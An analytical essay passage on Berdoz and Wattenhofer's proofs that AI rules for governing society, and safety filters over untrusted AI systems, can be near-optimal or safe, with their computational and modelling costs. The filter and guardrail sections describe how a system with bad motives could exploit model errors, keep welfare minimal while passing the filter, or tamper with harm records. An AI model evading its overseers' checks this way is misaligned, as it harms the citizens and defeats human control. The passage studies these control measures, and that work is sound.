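Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a near-optimal rule exists by constructing one. They adapt sparse sampling, a method that Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) developed in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* for problems with too many states to list. The method needs only a simulator that can draw a random next state for any state and action. It works out one action for the current state and starts again when the next state arrives, so it never writes out a complete decision rule.

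In the tax example, suppose the agent compares a low-tax and a high-tax schedule, looks two years ahead, and simulates three futures for each choice, with γ set to 0.9. It first uses the world model to draw three states the country might be in after a year of low taxes. A sample of citizens, whom Berdoz and Wattenhofer call assessors, report how satisfied they would be in each state. Their reports give the three states welfare values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, an average of 0.7.

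From each of these states, the agent simulates choosing again, with three further futures for each schedule. The better schedule in each state gives average second-year welfare of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 respectively, for an overall average of 0.4. The low-tax schedule scores 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.06. If the same procedure gives the high-tax schedule 0.6 in the first year and 0.7 in the second, that schedule scores 1.23, and the agent picks high taxes.

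The general version applies the same calculation at every level:

Q_h(s, a) = (average welfare of K imagined next states) + γ × (average of V_{h−1} over C imagined next states)

V_h(s) = the highest Q_h(s, a) over all actions a

Q_h is the estimated value of taking action a in state s when h years of look-ahead remain, and V_h is the value of the best action. With no years left, the estimate is zero. The agent starts from the last imagined year, works backwards to the present, and takes the action with the highest estimated value. The accuracy of the estimates depends on the look-ahead H, the number n of assessors, and the sample sizes K and C. The small example used the same three futures for both averages, but the general method draws separate futures for each.

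A few futures can represent an enormous range of possible societies because the agent only needs to estimate their average value. Kearns and colleagues explain that a small sample can give a good estimate of that average even when it is a very poor picture of all the possible next states. Similarly, the number of people a pollster must interview to estimate an average depends on the accuracy she wants, and hardly at all on the size of the country.

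Kearns and colleagues assumed that the simulator was correct and that it reported the reward of each action. Berdoz and Wattenhofer can assume neither, because the agent has only an approximate model of society and must ask people how good each future would be. Most of the new work in their proof deals with these two changes.

### How the errors add up

Each estimate in the calculation can be wrong for four reasons:

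- The assessors may differ from the whole population. An inequality for samples drawn without replacement limits the chance of a large difference.
- The model's probabilities may be wrong. If the KL divergence is at most d, Pinsker's inequality implies that the model misjudges the probability of any event by at most √(d/2). Berdoz and Wattenhofer convert this into a limit on the error in expected welfare.
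- The agent imagines only some of the futures that the model allows. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, limits this error.
- The agent ignores everything after year H. Discounting makes the neglected welfare small if H is large.

Let γ be 0.9, and let e be the total of these errors at one level of the calculation. Each estimate builds on estimates for the following year, which contain their own errors, so the accumulated error at the top is at most e + 0.9e + 0.81e + …, which equals 10e.

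The agent then picks the action with the highest estimate. In the worst case, it has underestimated the best action by 10e and overestimated an inferior one by 10e, so a single decision can lose up to 20e in value. If it makes a mistake this large every year, the discounted losses add up to 200e. Therefore e must be below 0.005, on the scale from 0 to 1, to keep the total loss below an ε of 1.

With a perfect model, Berdoz and Wattenhofer divide this allowance of 0.005 equally among the assessors, the sample of K futures, the sample of C futures and the limited look-ahead, so each may contribute 0.00125. If the model is imperfect, its error is subtracted from the allowance first, and a divergence of exactly 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ uses up the whole 0.005. A model just inside this limit satisfies Theorem 2, but the agent would need an almost unlimited number of imagined futures because so little of the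 allowance would remain.

Sampling errors stay within these limits only with high probability, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer add up the failure probabilities of all the estimates in the calculation and keep the sum below δ. They include only a fixed number of initial decisions, because discounting makes the later ones negligible. In a second version of the guarantee, δ is zero and they count the loss from unlucky samples as part of ε. The rule is then certain to be near-optimal on average over the agent's own sampling, although an unlucky sample can still produce a bad decision.

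One line of the published proof mistakenly replaces the previous line's C with K, which understates the number of estimates that could fail. This does not affect the figures below, because the prescribed K is much larger than it needs to be. In cases where the prescribed K is too small, a larger K would correct the mistake.

### What the calculation would cost

Theorem 3 gives values of H, K, C and n that are sufficient for the guarantee. The figures below come from applying it to the country of ten million people, with ten schedules, ε at a tenth of ΔW, δ at 0.05 and average satisfaction as the welfare function. The last three rows assume a perfect world model.

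| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence must be below | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Permitted error on one fifty–fifty event, in percentage points | 0.6 | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| Years of look-ahead | 8 | 64 | 144 |
| Imagined states, roughly | 10⁶⁰ | 10⁷⁵⁴ | 10¹⁹³⁶ |
| Assessors | 3.6 million | 9.94 million | 9.99 million |

For γ = 0.9, K is about 800 million and C about 65 billion. Each imagined state therefore has about 650 billion successors, 65 billion for each schedule. The tree branches this way for 64 years, so it contains far more states than the observable universe has atoms (about 10⁸⁰). The agent would have to repeat the calculation every year, and each assessor would have to rate almost all of the imagined states each time.

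The calculation would be too large even without uncertainty about the future. If every schedule had exactly one possible outcome, choosing among ten schedules each year for 64 years would still allow 10⁶⁴ different sequences. Making the agent more impatient does not shrink the calculation enough either. At a γ of 0.5, welfare ten years ahead counts about a thousandth as much as welfare today, and the calculation still requires about 10⁶⁰ states.

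Even so, sparse sampling is a reasonable choice for an existence proof. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the best general method that can query any state needs a number of samples proportional to the number of states. If the description of society recorded one yes-or-no fact about each of ten million citizens, the number of possible states would have about three million digits, whereas 10⁷⁵⁴ has 755. With infinitely many states, such a method would never finish. The number of samples that sparse sampling needs doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the look-ahead, so the survey describes the method as practical only for short horizons or moderate discount factors.

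Berdoz and Wattenhofer call a rule computable if the amount of computation it requires does not depend on the number of possible states. A computable rule requires only a finite calculation, but they say they are not yet looking for an efficient rule, whose computation would grow only polynomially as the tolerances shrink.

### Why a sample of citizens is hardly a sample

Under the theorem, the agent can leave out only about 62,000 of the ten million citizens when γ = 0.9. An ordinary opinion poll, by contrast, might interview a thousand people. There are two reasons for the difference.

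The first is accuracy. The assessors may add an error of at most 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's inequality implies that about 1.06 million assessors would be enough to rate one imagined state this accurately with 95 per cent confidence. That is a very large poll, but almost nine million people would not have to take part.

The other reason is the number of states. The proof adds up the chances of failure over the entire tree, so each estimate must have only a tiny chance of being wrong. At the prescribed K, the allowed chance is below one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. No ordinary sample can give such confidence, so almost the whole population would have to serve as assessors.

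The figure is a worst case because the proof assumes nothing about how satisfaction varies from person to person. If most people gave similar ratings, a smaller sample would be enough. Berdoz and Wattenhofer suggest that later work could add assumptions about this variation and use a sharper inequality. But those assumptions would need checking, because a small sample is likely to miss a small group whose lives differ greatly from everyone else's.

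Welfare functions that give more weight to badly off people need even larger samples. On a satisfaction scale from 1 to 10, with the same relative accuracy and 95 per cent confidence for one state, the inequality requires about 4.4 million assessors for the geometric mean, compared with 1.06 million for the average. A few very low ratings can lower the geometric mean a lot, so it matters more whether the sample includes them.

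Sampling doesn't work under the "worst-off person" rule. Suppose Carla's satisfaction is 1 and the other 9,999,999 citizens are all at 9. If the sample leaves Carla out, the agent sets the country's welfare at 9 instead of 1. A sample of n people out of N misses her with probability 1 − n/N, so a sample of half the country misses her half the time, and a sample of 9.5 million misses her one time in twenty. Under the average rule, each additional assessor cuts the upper limit on the probability of a large error by at least a constant factor, so the limit soon becomes tiny.

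The agent would also need to find the worst-off person in every imagined state, who may be someone different each time, and it can be sure of doing so only by asking everyone. This is why the theorems leave out the worst-off rule and its opposite, the best-off rule. But if all ten million citizens rate every state, there is no sampling error, and the rest of the proof works for these two rules as well. For γ = 0.9, that is less than 1 per cent more people than the theorem already requires for the average.

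### Whether a cheaper calculation could do the job

Kearns and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, no planner can avoid computation that grows exponentially with how far ahead it looks. An agent that uses its world model only as a black box for drawing random futures will therefore face this growth in some possible societies. A method that needs less computation has to exploit something about the society or change the objective.

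Sparse sampling normally assigns a value of zero to everything after the last imagined year, but the version in *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) allows an estimate of the remaining value instead. If economists could estimate the country's total future welfare from any state to within a tenth of ΔW, the same proof would need 42 years of look-ahead instead of 64, but the tree would still contain more than 10⁴⁸⁰ states.

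*Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) removes the branching. The agent draws one common pool of states for each future year and evaluates all its options against that pool, instead of imagining separate futures for every choice. If a state is twice as likely after a tax rise as it is in the pool, it gets double weight when the agent evaluates the tax rise. The pools need not multiply in size from year to year, and under certain conditions the computation grows only polynomially with the number of years the agent looks ahead. In simulated control tasks with long horizons, the method did substantially better than planners that search a tree, or came close to the optimum.

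The most important condition for government is overlap, meaning that the pool must contain enough of the states each action could lead to. This is plausible for two similar tax schedules that the agent describes with a few economic variables. It is much less plausible when the state includes the circumstances of ten million people, because two imagined societies will then almost always differ in some detail, and most states in the pool will have practically no weight for any one action. The version that Lev-Yehudi and Indelman tested also requires the model to calculate the probability of a given future, which is harder than drawing one at random.

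*Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (2026) changes the objective by adding a bonus for spreading choices over several actions. The bonus makes the value of a state vary more smoothly, so it is easier to estimate. The planner needs far fewer simulator calls than sparse sampling if the bonus is large, but has no advantage if it is small. A governing agent would therefore save computation only if the government rewarded it substantially for choosing tax schedules partly at random. The public would have good reason to object, since the agent would no longer be maximising their welfare.

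### Whether a less accurate model could do the job

Theorem 2 gives a sufficient condition. It does not show that a near-optimal rule is impossible when the model's divergence exceeds the limit, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer do not claim that it does. Part of the accuracy requirement comes from their method of proof.

One of the proof's loose steps converts errors in probability into errors in expected welfare. Suppose the model misjudges the chance of any event by at most one percentage point, and welfare lies between 0 and 1. Expected welfare can then be wrong by at most 0.01, but the lemma allows for an error of 0.02. Correcting this alone would make the limit on the divergence four times as large.

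A standard result called the simulation lemma gives a larger saving. It limits the difference between a decision rule's value in a model and its value in reality. As *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, this difference grows with the square of 1/(1−γ), whereas the loss from a wrong model in Berdoz and Wattenhofer's proof grows with the cube.

In the tax example, γ is again 0.9. Let x be the model's largest error about the probability of any event. The simulation lemma implies that the model's estimate of any decision rule's value is off by at most 100x. If the agent picks the rule with the highest estimated value, that estimate may be 100x too high and the estimate for the truly best rule 100x too low, so the agent loses at most 200x. The corresponding figure in Berdoz and Wattenhofer's proof is 4,000x.

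To keep the loss below 1, x must then be below 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.025. The limit on the KL divergence rises by a factor of 400, from 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. The rule also remains computable in the same sense, because the original algorithm of Kearns and colleagues can get arbitrarily close to the model's best rule if every citizen rates the imagined states.

This difference can determine whether the guarantee is meaningful. Suppose the best available model is off by one percentage point on the probability of a single fifty-fifty event. Theorem 2 then cannot guarantee any ε below four times ΔW, which is meaningless because no rule can lose more than ΔW. The simulation lemma limits the loss to a fifth of ΔW, a weak but meaningful guarantee.

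In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) found that the usual versions of the lemma give loose bounds, which become useless when γ is close to 1. They derived a bound that is exact, including its constants, so the error is that large for some decision processes. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from their result that further progress must come from how people train models, since a sharper analysis of the same errors cannot provide it.

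Small errors can grow, as a simple example shows. Suppose a tax schedule keeps welfare at 1 but carries a yearly 0.6 per cent risk of a collapse that would leave it at 0 forever, and in the model this risk is only 0.1 per cent. With γ at 0.9, the true value of keeping the schedule is 9.43, but the model's estimate is 9.90. The model's yearly risk is off by only half a percentage point, yet its estimate is too high by 0.47, almost as much as the 0.5 that the simulation lemma allows. A better proof cannot remove this kind of error, because the collapse is more likely than the agent's model predicts.

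Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that such rules could serve as a primary tool for social decisions, because the rules would only maximise "a dubious approximation of social welfare". The smallest ε that anyone can guarantee depends on how accurate the model is, which in turn depends on the state of knowledge. Nobody can measure that accuracy exactly without already knowing the true probabilities, so they suggest using a conservative estimate. They expect more efficient planning to solve only part of the problem, because prediction would still be difficult. They therefore propose a weaker guarantee, which uses the same calculation only to block ruinous actions.

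## Blocking ruinous decisions by an untrusted system

A government that cannot find the best decision may still be able to avoid the worst ones. Berdoz and Wattenhofer would let any AI system, such as one built on a large language model, choose among the delegated actions after a safety filter has removed the ruinous ones. The filter relies only on the world model and the citizens' ratings, so nobody has to know the system's motives or inner workings.

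### The floor and the test

Berdoz and Wattenhofer call a state of society destructive if no decision rule, however good, could achieve an expected discounted welfare of at least ω (omega) from there. Such a state may still bring high satisfaction at first. A decision rule is safe if, in every state, each action it might take satisfies

E[V*(s′)] ≥ ω

with probability at least 1−δ. Here s′ is next year's state and V*(s′) is the discounted welfare that the best possible decision rule would achieve from s′ onwards. At a γ of 0.9, where discounted welfare runs from 0 to 10, a floor of 5 is worth as much as a yearly welfare of 0.5 forever.

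Theorem 8 turns this definition into a test. The agent estimates the value of each action with the same planning method as before, and the filter permits an action only if

estimated value ≥ γω + U_max + α

U_max is the highest possible satisfaction level, and α is a margin for errors. The true value of an action is r + γE[V*(s′)], where r is next year's expected welfare. If the estimate is wrong by at most α, an action that passes the test satisfies

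r + γE[V*(s′)] ≥ γω + U_max.

Since r cannot exceed U_max, E[V*(s′)] must be at least ω.

The U_max term stops a large immediate gain from making up for a ruined future. With a floor of 5 and no estimation error, an action needs a value of 5.5. A tax cut that raises welfare to 1 next year but leaves a future worth at most 4 has a value of at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the filter blocks it. But the filter also blocks some worthwhile sacrifices. A reform that lowers welfare to 0.2 next year and leaves a future worth 5.8 has a value of 5.42, so the filter blocks it even though 5.8 is above the floor. A filter that estimated only E[V*(s′)] would let this reform through.

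The margin α is the sum of three terms:

- 2ΔU·d′/(1−γ)² covers errors in the world model. ΔU is the width of the satisfaction scale, and d′ is an upper limit, calculated from the KL divergence, on how far the model misjudges the probability of any event.
- The second term covers unlucky samples. It shrinks as more citizens rate the imagined states and as the agent imagines more of them, and it grows as δ gets smaller.
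- γ^H·ΔU/(1−γ) covers the welfare that the agent ignores because it looks only H years ahead.

The theorem holds for any number of assessors, imagined states and years of look-ahead. A crude calculation makes the margin larger, so the filter blocks more actions, but the guarantee remains valid.

After removing the blocked actions, the filter has to rescale the probabilities of the rest. Suppose the system would pick three schedules with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the filter blocks the third. The other two have a combined probability, Π, of 0.8, and dividing each by 0.8 gives 62.5 and 37.5 per cent. Berdoz and Wattenhofer divide by 1−Π instead, in both the preprint and the conference proceedings, which would give 250 and 150 per cent. This is presumably a slip, and it does not affect Theorem 8, because the proof depends only on which actions remain possible.

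### How accurate the model must be for the filter

With γ at 0.9 and the floor at 5, the highest value any action can have is 10, and the threshold is 5.5 + α. The filter can therefore permit an action only if α is at most 4.5. If the world model is the only source of error, its error on a fifty–fifty event can be at most about 2.25 percentage points, which is 90 times the 0.025 points allowed under the near-optimal guarantee.

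Most of the difference is because the filter requires only one accurate estimate at a time. The near-optimal guarantee must also cover the agent's mistakes in every later decision, which multiplies the effect of a model error by 20. The remaining factor of 4.5 comes from the filter's larger allowance, which is 4.5 compared with an ε of 1.

An action does not pass easily just because the model is within the limit, however:

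| Model's error on a fifty–fifty event, in percentage points | Margin α | Lowest estimated value that passes | Same value as a constant yearly welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6.5 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 2 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| 2.25 | 4.5 | 10 | 1 |

If the model's error is 2.25 points, the filter permits only an action that the model predicts will lead to perfect satisfaction for everyone, forever. If the error is larger, the filter blocks everything. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that a poor model would make the filter useless in this way. Even if the floor were lowered to 0, which every action meets, the filter would still block every action if the model's error exceeded 4.5 points.

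These limits again assume a single uncertain event. If there is instead one independent fifty–fifty event for each of the ten million citizens, the permitted error is about 0.0007 points per event. With γ at 0.95 and the floor again halfway up the range, the limit for a single event falls to about 1.2 points.

The filter reduces the computation much less. Suppose the model is perfect, all ten million citizens rate every imagined state, and δ is 5 per cent. With ten schedules and a floor of 5, the margin for sampling and limited look-ahead is still so large that nothing can pass unless the agent imagines more than 10¹⁰⁰ states. A planning method that needs less computation could replace sparse sampling here, because the proof requires only an estimate with a known maximum error.

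### What a safe system may still do

The floor applies to an average over possible futures. A decision with a 90 per cent chance of the best possible future and a 10 per cent chance of the worst averages 90 per cent of the maximum, so it satisfies a floor set at that level. At a floor of 5, a decision with a 40 per cent chance of permanent ruin can be acceptable if the other 60 per cent leads to a future worth 10, because the average is 6. If expected welfare next year is 0.6, the action's value is 6, which is acceptable if α is at most 0.5.

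Society could raise the floor to exclude such gambles. A floor of 9.95 on the average would cap the chance of a future worth less than 5 at 1 per cent. But the filter would then block every action unless the model's error on a fifty–fifty event was below about 0.023 points, which is slightly stricter than the near-optimal guarantee. Limiting the probability of ruin directly would be better, but Theorem 8 does not do this.

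Discounting also makes distant ruin look acceptable. A decision could bring perfect welfare next year and for ten years after that, followed by an unavoidable collapse to zero forever. At a γ of 0.9, the future it leaves is worth 6.5, so it meets a floor of 5. The action's value is about 6.9, so it also passes the test if the margin is small, even though the decision is unsafe for people who will be alive in twelve years.

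The most serious weakness is that V* measures what an ideal ruler could achieve, but the untrusted system will be ruling. Suppose one tax schedule always gives a welfare of 1 in the following year, another gives 0, and neither has lasting effects. The best possible future is worth 10 in every state, because a ruler could switch to the good schedule at any time. The bad schedule therefore has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and passes every year if α is at most 3.5. A system that always chose it would count as safe while keeping the country at the lowest possible welfare forever.

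The filter thus protects a society's ability to recover, but someone other than the system may have to carry out the recovery. This protection is still valuable, because a country can repeal a bad tax law but cannot undo a nuclear war. It is much less valuable to a country that cannot replace the system.

### Risk over many decisions

Berdoz and Wattenhofer propose bounding the probability of a destructive decision by δ, which they write would remove an AI system's brittleness "fully". The bound applies to each decision separately, so the risk accumulates. If each decision has a 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 18 per cent over twenty independent decisions and 50 per cent over 69. These figures are upper limits, because the inequalities behind them assume the worst case and a failure matters only if the system picks a ruinous action that the filter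 has let through.

The proof limits the estimation error for each action separately, not for all of them together. If all ten schedules are ruinous and each has a 1 per cent chance of passing by mistake, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 10 per cent, and a system with bad motives would choose one that passed.

Designers can solve both problems by reducing δ. The margin depends on δ only through the square root of a logarithm, so they can reduce δ a hundredfold without making the filter much stricter. They could also lower δ each year so that the total risk stays below 1 per cent however long the system governs.

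A smaller δ gives no protection against errors in the world model. Designers have to include a bound on the model's error in the margin, and if the true error is larger, the filter may pass the same ruinous action every year. As in Theorem 2, the bound must hold for every state and action, because a system that wanted to get around the filter would look for the model's worst mistakes. The requirement looks excessive for a system without that aim, since it would seldom come across those mistakes.

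### When no action passes

If the filter blocks every action, the system stops operating, and this may be a sign that society is already in a destructive state. Berdoz and Wattenhofer say that society is then guaranteed, with high probability, not to be in such a state. Their definition does not support this, because it ensures only that the states an action could lead to are good enough on average, so a permitted action can still end in ruin. Once society is in a destructive state, the filter will almost certainly block everything, because no action there can reach the threshold.

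The filter can also block every action in a country that is doing reasonably well. If the best possible future is worth 5.2, the state is above the floor of 5, but no action reaches the 5.5 it needs to be permitted. Even with a perfect model, the system could take a permitted action one year and have no permitted action the next.

Doing nothing is also a decision. In the tax example, it might keep last year's schedule in force, or it might let the law expire and leave the state without revenue. A Markov decision process requires an action at every step, so "keep last year's schedule" has to be on the list, and the filter may reject it too. After a lost war or a banking crash, all ten schedules might fall below the floor, and the country would still need the least bad one. The filter doesn't rank options below the floor, so a constitution would have to name a person or body to take over in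 these cases, when governing is hardest.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 survey, describes two alternatives to action masking, which removes unsafe actions from the system's options. Action replacement substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one. Action projection picks the safe action closest to the one the system proposed. If a system proposed a top tax rate of 60 per cent and only rates up to 50 per cent were safe, projection would set the rate at 50 per cent. Both methods require at least one safe action to be available.

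### Shields

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and researchers in the field developed filters called shields to prevent harmful trials. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) places the shield either before the learner, where it provides a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces an unsafe choice. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's filter is the first type, but it measures safety by expected welfare, whereas shields usually enforce a rule about which states the system must never enter.

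Some shields are designed for the worst case instead of an average. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) counts a state as safe only if the system has a strategy that keeps it among the safe states whatever the environment does. This rule would block the gamble with a 40 per cent chance of ruin. In government it would probably block every other decision too, because some possible sequence of wars and epidemics would ruin the country under any tax schedule.

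A limit on the total probability of breaking the rule lies between these extremes. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) give the system a "violation budget" for its whole period of operation. Suppose a society accepts a 5 per cent chance that the state ever defaults on its debts. A proposed tax schedule will lead to either a boom or a slump, and the lowest achievable risk of default is 1 per cent after a boom and 9 per cent after a slump. If the two are equally likely, the overall risk is 5 per cent, and the shield permits the schedule. If the data show only that the chance of a slump is between 40 and 60 per cent, the shield uses 60 per cent, which raises the overall risk to 5.8 per cent, and it blocks the schedule.

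This design avoids two weaknesses of Theorem 8. The budget covers the whole run, so the risk cannot build up from one decision to the next. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that after any series of permitted actions, the system still has a permitted way to continue. But a government has no natural end date. If even the best ruler faces a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of default, the cumulative risk passes 5 per cent after about 51 years and approaches certainty over time. A violation budget would therefore make sense only for a fixed term of office.

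In 2024, Berdoz and Wattenhofer objected that existing planning methods mostly assumed the true probabilities were known. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues remove that assumption, at least for small problems, by calculating a range for each probability from samples. They tested their shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with from 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. With too few samples, they sometimes could not build a shield. With somewhat more, the shields kept to the required safety level but earned low rewards, and with many samples they did almost as well as a shield built from the true probabilities. A shield built by treating the estimated probabilities as exact often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit when the number of samples was small or moderate.

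A country could not collect this much data. If it used the same schedule ten times in the same circumstances without a default, the formula that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use would still allow a yearly risk of default of up to about 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. They point out that no number of samples can prove an event impossible unless one assumes a minimum probability for everything that can happen. Their method also requires a finite description of everything relevant to safety. Recent demonstrations of shielding involve much simpler worlds than a country. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses a slippery cliff beside lava and a grid where an adversary chases the agent.

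### A cautious committee of theories

Another way to deal with an uncertain model is to keep several models and rely on the more pessimistic ones. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) start with a collection of theories about the world and use Bayes' rule to update each theory's weight as data arrive. Before the agent acts, a guardrail finds which of the theories that remain plausible predicts the highest probability of harm. It rejects the action if that probability is above a threshold.

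Suppose three theories of the economy have weights of 70, 25 and 5 per cent, and the risk that a new tax schedule causes a collapse is 1, 2 and 40 per cent under each respectively. The weighted average risk is 3.2 per cent, so a guardrail that used the average with a 10 per cent threshold would accept the schedule. A guardrail that used the highest risk under any plausible theory would reject it if the third theory counted as plausible. A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least a set share of the combined weight of itself and all likelier theories. The third theory's share is 5 per cent, so it would pass a cut-off of 3 per cent but not one of 10 per cent.

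Bengio and colleagues prove that if the cut-off is low enough, the highest predicted risk is at least as large as the true one with probability at least 1−δ. This probability covers all actions and times together, so the chance that the bound fails does not grow with each decision. The cut-off must be below δ multiplied by the initial weight of the true theory, so the true theory must be in the collection from the start. With a million equally weighted theories of society and δ at 5 per cent, the cut-off would have to be below one in twenty million, and almost any far-fetched theory could then block a decision.

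Their experiment shows this trade-off on a small scale. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown rewards, and if a reward exceeded a certain level, an "explosion" ended the episode. There were 1,024 possible reward patterns, all equally likely at the start. With a cut-off close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. With a cut-off close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions. The episode also ended when the guardrail rejected all ten options, which is harmless in a game.

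Even a guardrail that "cheated" by using the true theory, and so knew the exact risks, allowed many deaths when it accepted risks of up to 10 per cent per action. Bengio and colleagues calculate that a 10 per cent risk at each of 25 steps gives a total risk of about 93 per cent. A governing system would therefore need a limit on total risk as well as on the risk of each decision.

Bengio and colleagues list several problems to solve before such a guardrail could work in practice, including excessive caution and the computation needed to estimate the weights. They also ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. One possible loophole is to alter the records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, a theory that predicts harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well. An agent that could alter the records might then cause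 harm that never appears in the data. With a low enough cut-off, both theories would probably stay in the plausible set, and the guardrail could block the first attempt at tampering if the correct theory counted tampering as harmful. For a government, the records would include unemployment figures, hospital statistics and citizens' satisfaction reports, so a society would have good reason not to delegate control of its statistics office.

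## How well society can be predicted

The near-optimal guarantee and the safety filter both require an upper limit on the world model's worst error. Calculating it exactly would require the true probabilities, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer suggest a conservative estimate, but the main text of their paper gives no method for making one.

### What it would take to measure the error

A country's history doesn't show how likely its events were. If the model gave a trade agreement a 50 per cent chance of passing and it passed, the true chance could have been 50 per cent or 90. Forecasters usually check many 50 per cent forecasts together to see whether about half of the events occurred. Confirming a single 50 per cent forecast to within 0.025 percentage points, the error that the near-optimal guarantee allows when γ is 0.9, would take about 15 million independent repetitions of the same choice in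 the same circumstances. Confirming it to within the filter's limit of 2.25 points would take about 1,900. A government that sets taxes once a year gets one repetition a year, and the circumstances are never quite the same.

Pooling different events makes it easier to collect enough for a test, but it can hide errors. If half of the events had a true chance of 10 per cent and the other half 90 per cent, a model that gave them all 50 per cent would pass the test, even though every forecast was off by 40 percentage points. The theorems depend on the largest error, so a test that checks only the average is not enough.

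The logarithmic score, a standard way to grade forecasts, has a similar problem. It charges a forecaster more the less probability she gave to what actually happened. Over many forecasts, her average charge is the sum of two parts:

average score = uncertainty of the events themselves + KL divergence

Someone who forecasts 50 per cent for each toss of a fair coin scores about 0.69, and her KL divergence is zero. Someone who forecasts 50 per cent for events that a better-informed person could have predicted with certainty also scores about 0.69, but all of it is divergence. We can't tell these two cases apart from the score alone. We can compare scores to find which of two models is closer to the truth, which helps people improve their models, but we can't tell how far the better model still is from the truth.

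A conservative estimate would therefore have to rest partly on assumptions. Modellers could measure the error in familiar conditions and assume that it grows only slowly as conditions become less familiar. They might assume, for example, that a slightly different tax schedule has slightly different effects. They would also have to assign some probability to events that have never happened. Critics could examine these assumptions but could not test them, because there are no data on the states and actions they concern.

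A theorem with weaker requirements may be possible. The proofs use the KL divergence only to limit the model's error about two averages: next year's expected welfare and the expected value of the best achievable future. A model can be wrong about millions of details and still get both averages right. Surveys could check the welfare forecast each year, but they couldn't check the estimate for the best achievable future, because no country has had the best possible ruler.

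### Knowledge that nobody has collected

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central authority can have the knowledge it would need to plan an economy. Much of that knowledge is about particular times and places and is scattered among the people there, such as a shipper who knows which steamers would otherwise sail half empty. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a source of tin dries up, the price of tin rises, and its users use less without having to know why tin is scarcer.

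An AI system can process far more records than a planning office could in 1945, but this answers only part of Hayek's argument. Some knowledge does not exist as a record until someone has to make a decision. A workshop owner may not know what she would do under a 60 per cent tax until she faces one.

An agent choosing among ten tax schedules can leave prices alone and predict only the total response to each one, without planning the economy. An insurer similarly predicts next year's claims without knowing which drivers will crash. This approach works less well for a general government, which also decides where to build railways and which industries to subsidise.

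Research on births gives some support to both sides. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding by Sivak and colleagues that a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than much larger government registers did. The survey did better mainly because it asked people about their plans to have children. As Hayek would have expected, people had knowledge that wasn't in the registers, but a questionnaire was enough to collect it.

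### When people respond to the rule

The economist Robert Lucas raised a different objection in 1976. Historical data show how people behaved under the old rules, and people change their behaviour when the rules change. Suppose a country has always taxed high incomes at 40 per cent, and its records show that top earners report about the same income every year. An agent that relies on these records might set the rate at 60 per cent in odd years and 20 per cent in even years, expecting reported incomes to stay the same. Consultants would then delay their invoices until a low-tax year. The records were accurate, but reported incomes had been steady only because the tax rate had not changed.

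A world model can include people's response to this year's schedule, because it gives separate probabilities for each action. But people also respond to the schedules they expect later. A tax cut may encourage investment if investors think it will last, and do little if they expect the agent to reverse it next year. Their expectations depend on the agent's decision rule, but the probabilities in Berdoz and Wattenhofer's model depend only on the present state and the action. An agent that uses the same probabilities to compare two decision rules may therefore misjudge both. Including people's expectations in the state would solve this formally, but the model would then have to predict how people form expectations about an AI ruler, which no country has ever had.

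Economists usually respond to Lucas by modelling people's aims instead of their past behaviour, assuming that those aims stay the same when the tax code changes. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) do this with simulated taxpayers who learn to pursue their own interests while a simulated planner learns to tax them. They write that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique". That is true inside the simulation, but it holds for a real economy only if real taxpayers have the same aims as the simulated ones and pursue them about as skilfully.

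### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also change behaviour by itself. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that considers an applicant likely to default and so charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

Retraining the model on new data sometimes solves the problem. Suppose an agency forecasts whether districts will grow, and investors follow its forecasts. In well-placed districts the chance of growth is 70 per cent when the forecast is 50, and each 10-point increase in the forecast attracts enough investment to raise that chance by 2 points. If the agency starts by forecasting 50 per cent, it sees growth in 70 per cent of these districts. It forecasts 70 the next year, and the chance rises to 74. It then forecasts 74, and the chance rises to 74.8. The forecasts settle at 75 per cent,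 where they match the true chance. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it has helped to produce gives the same model.

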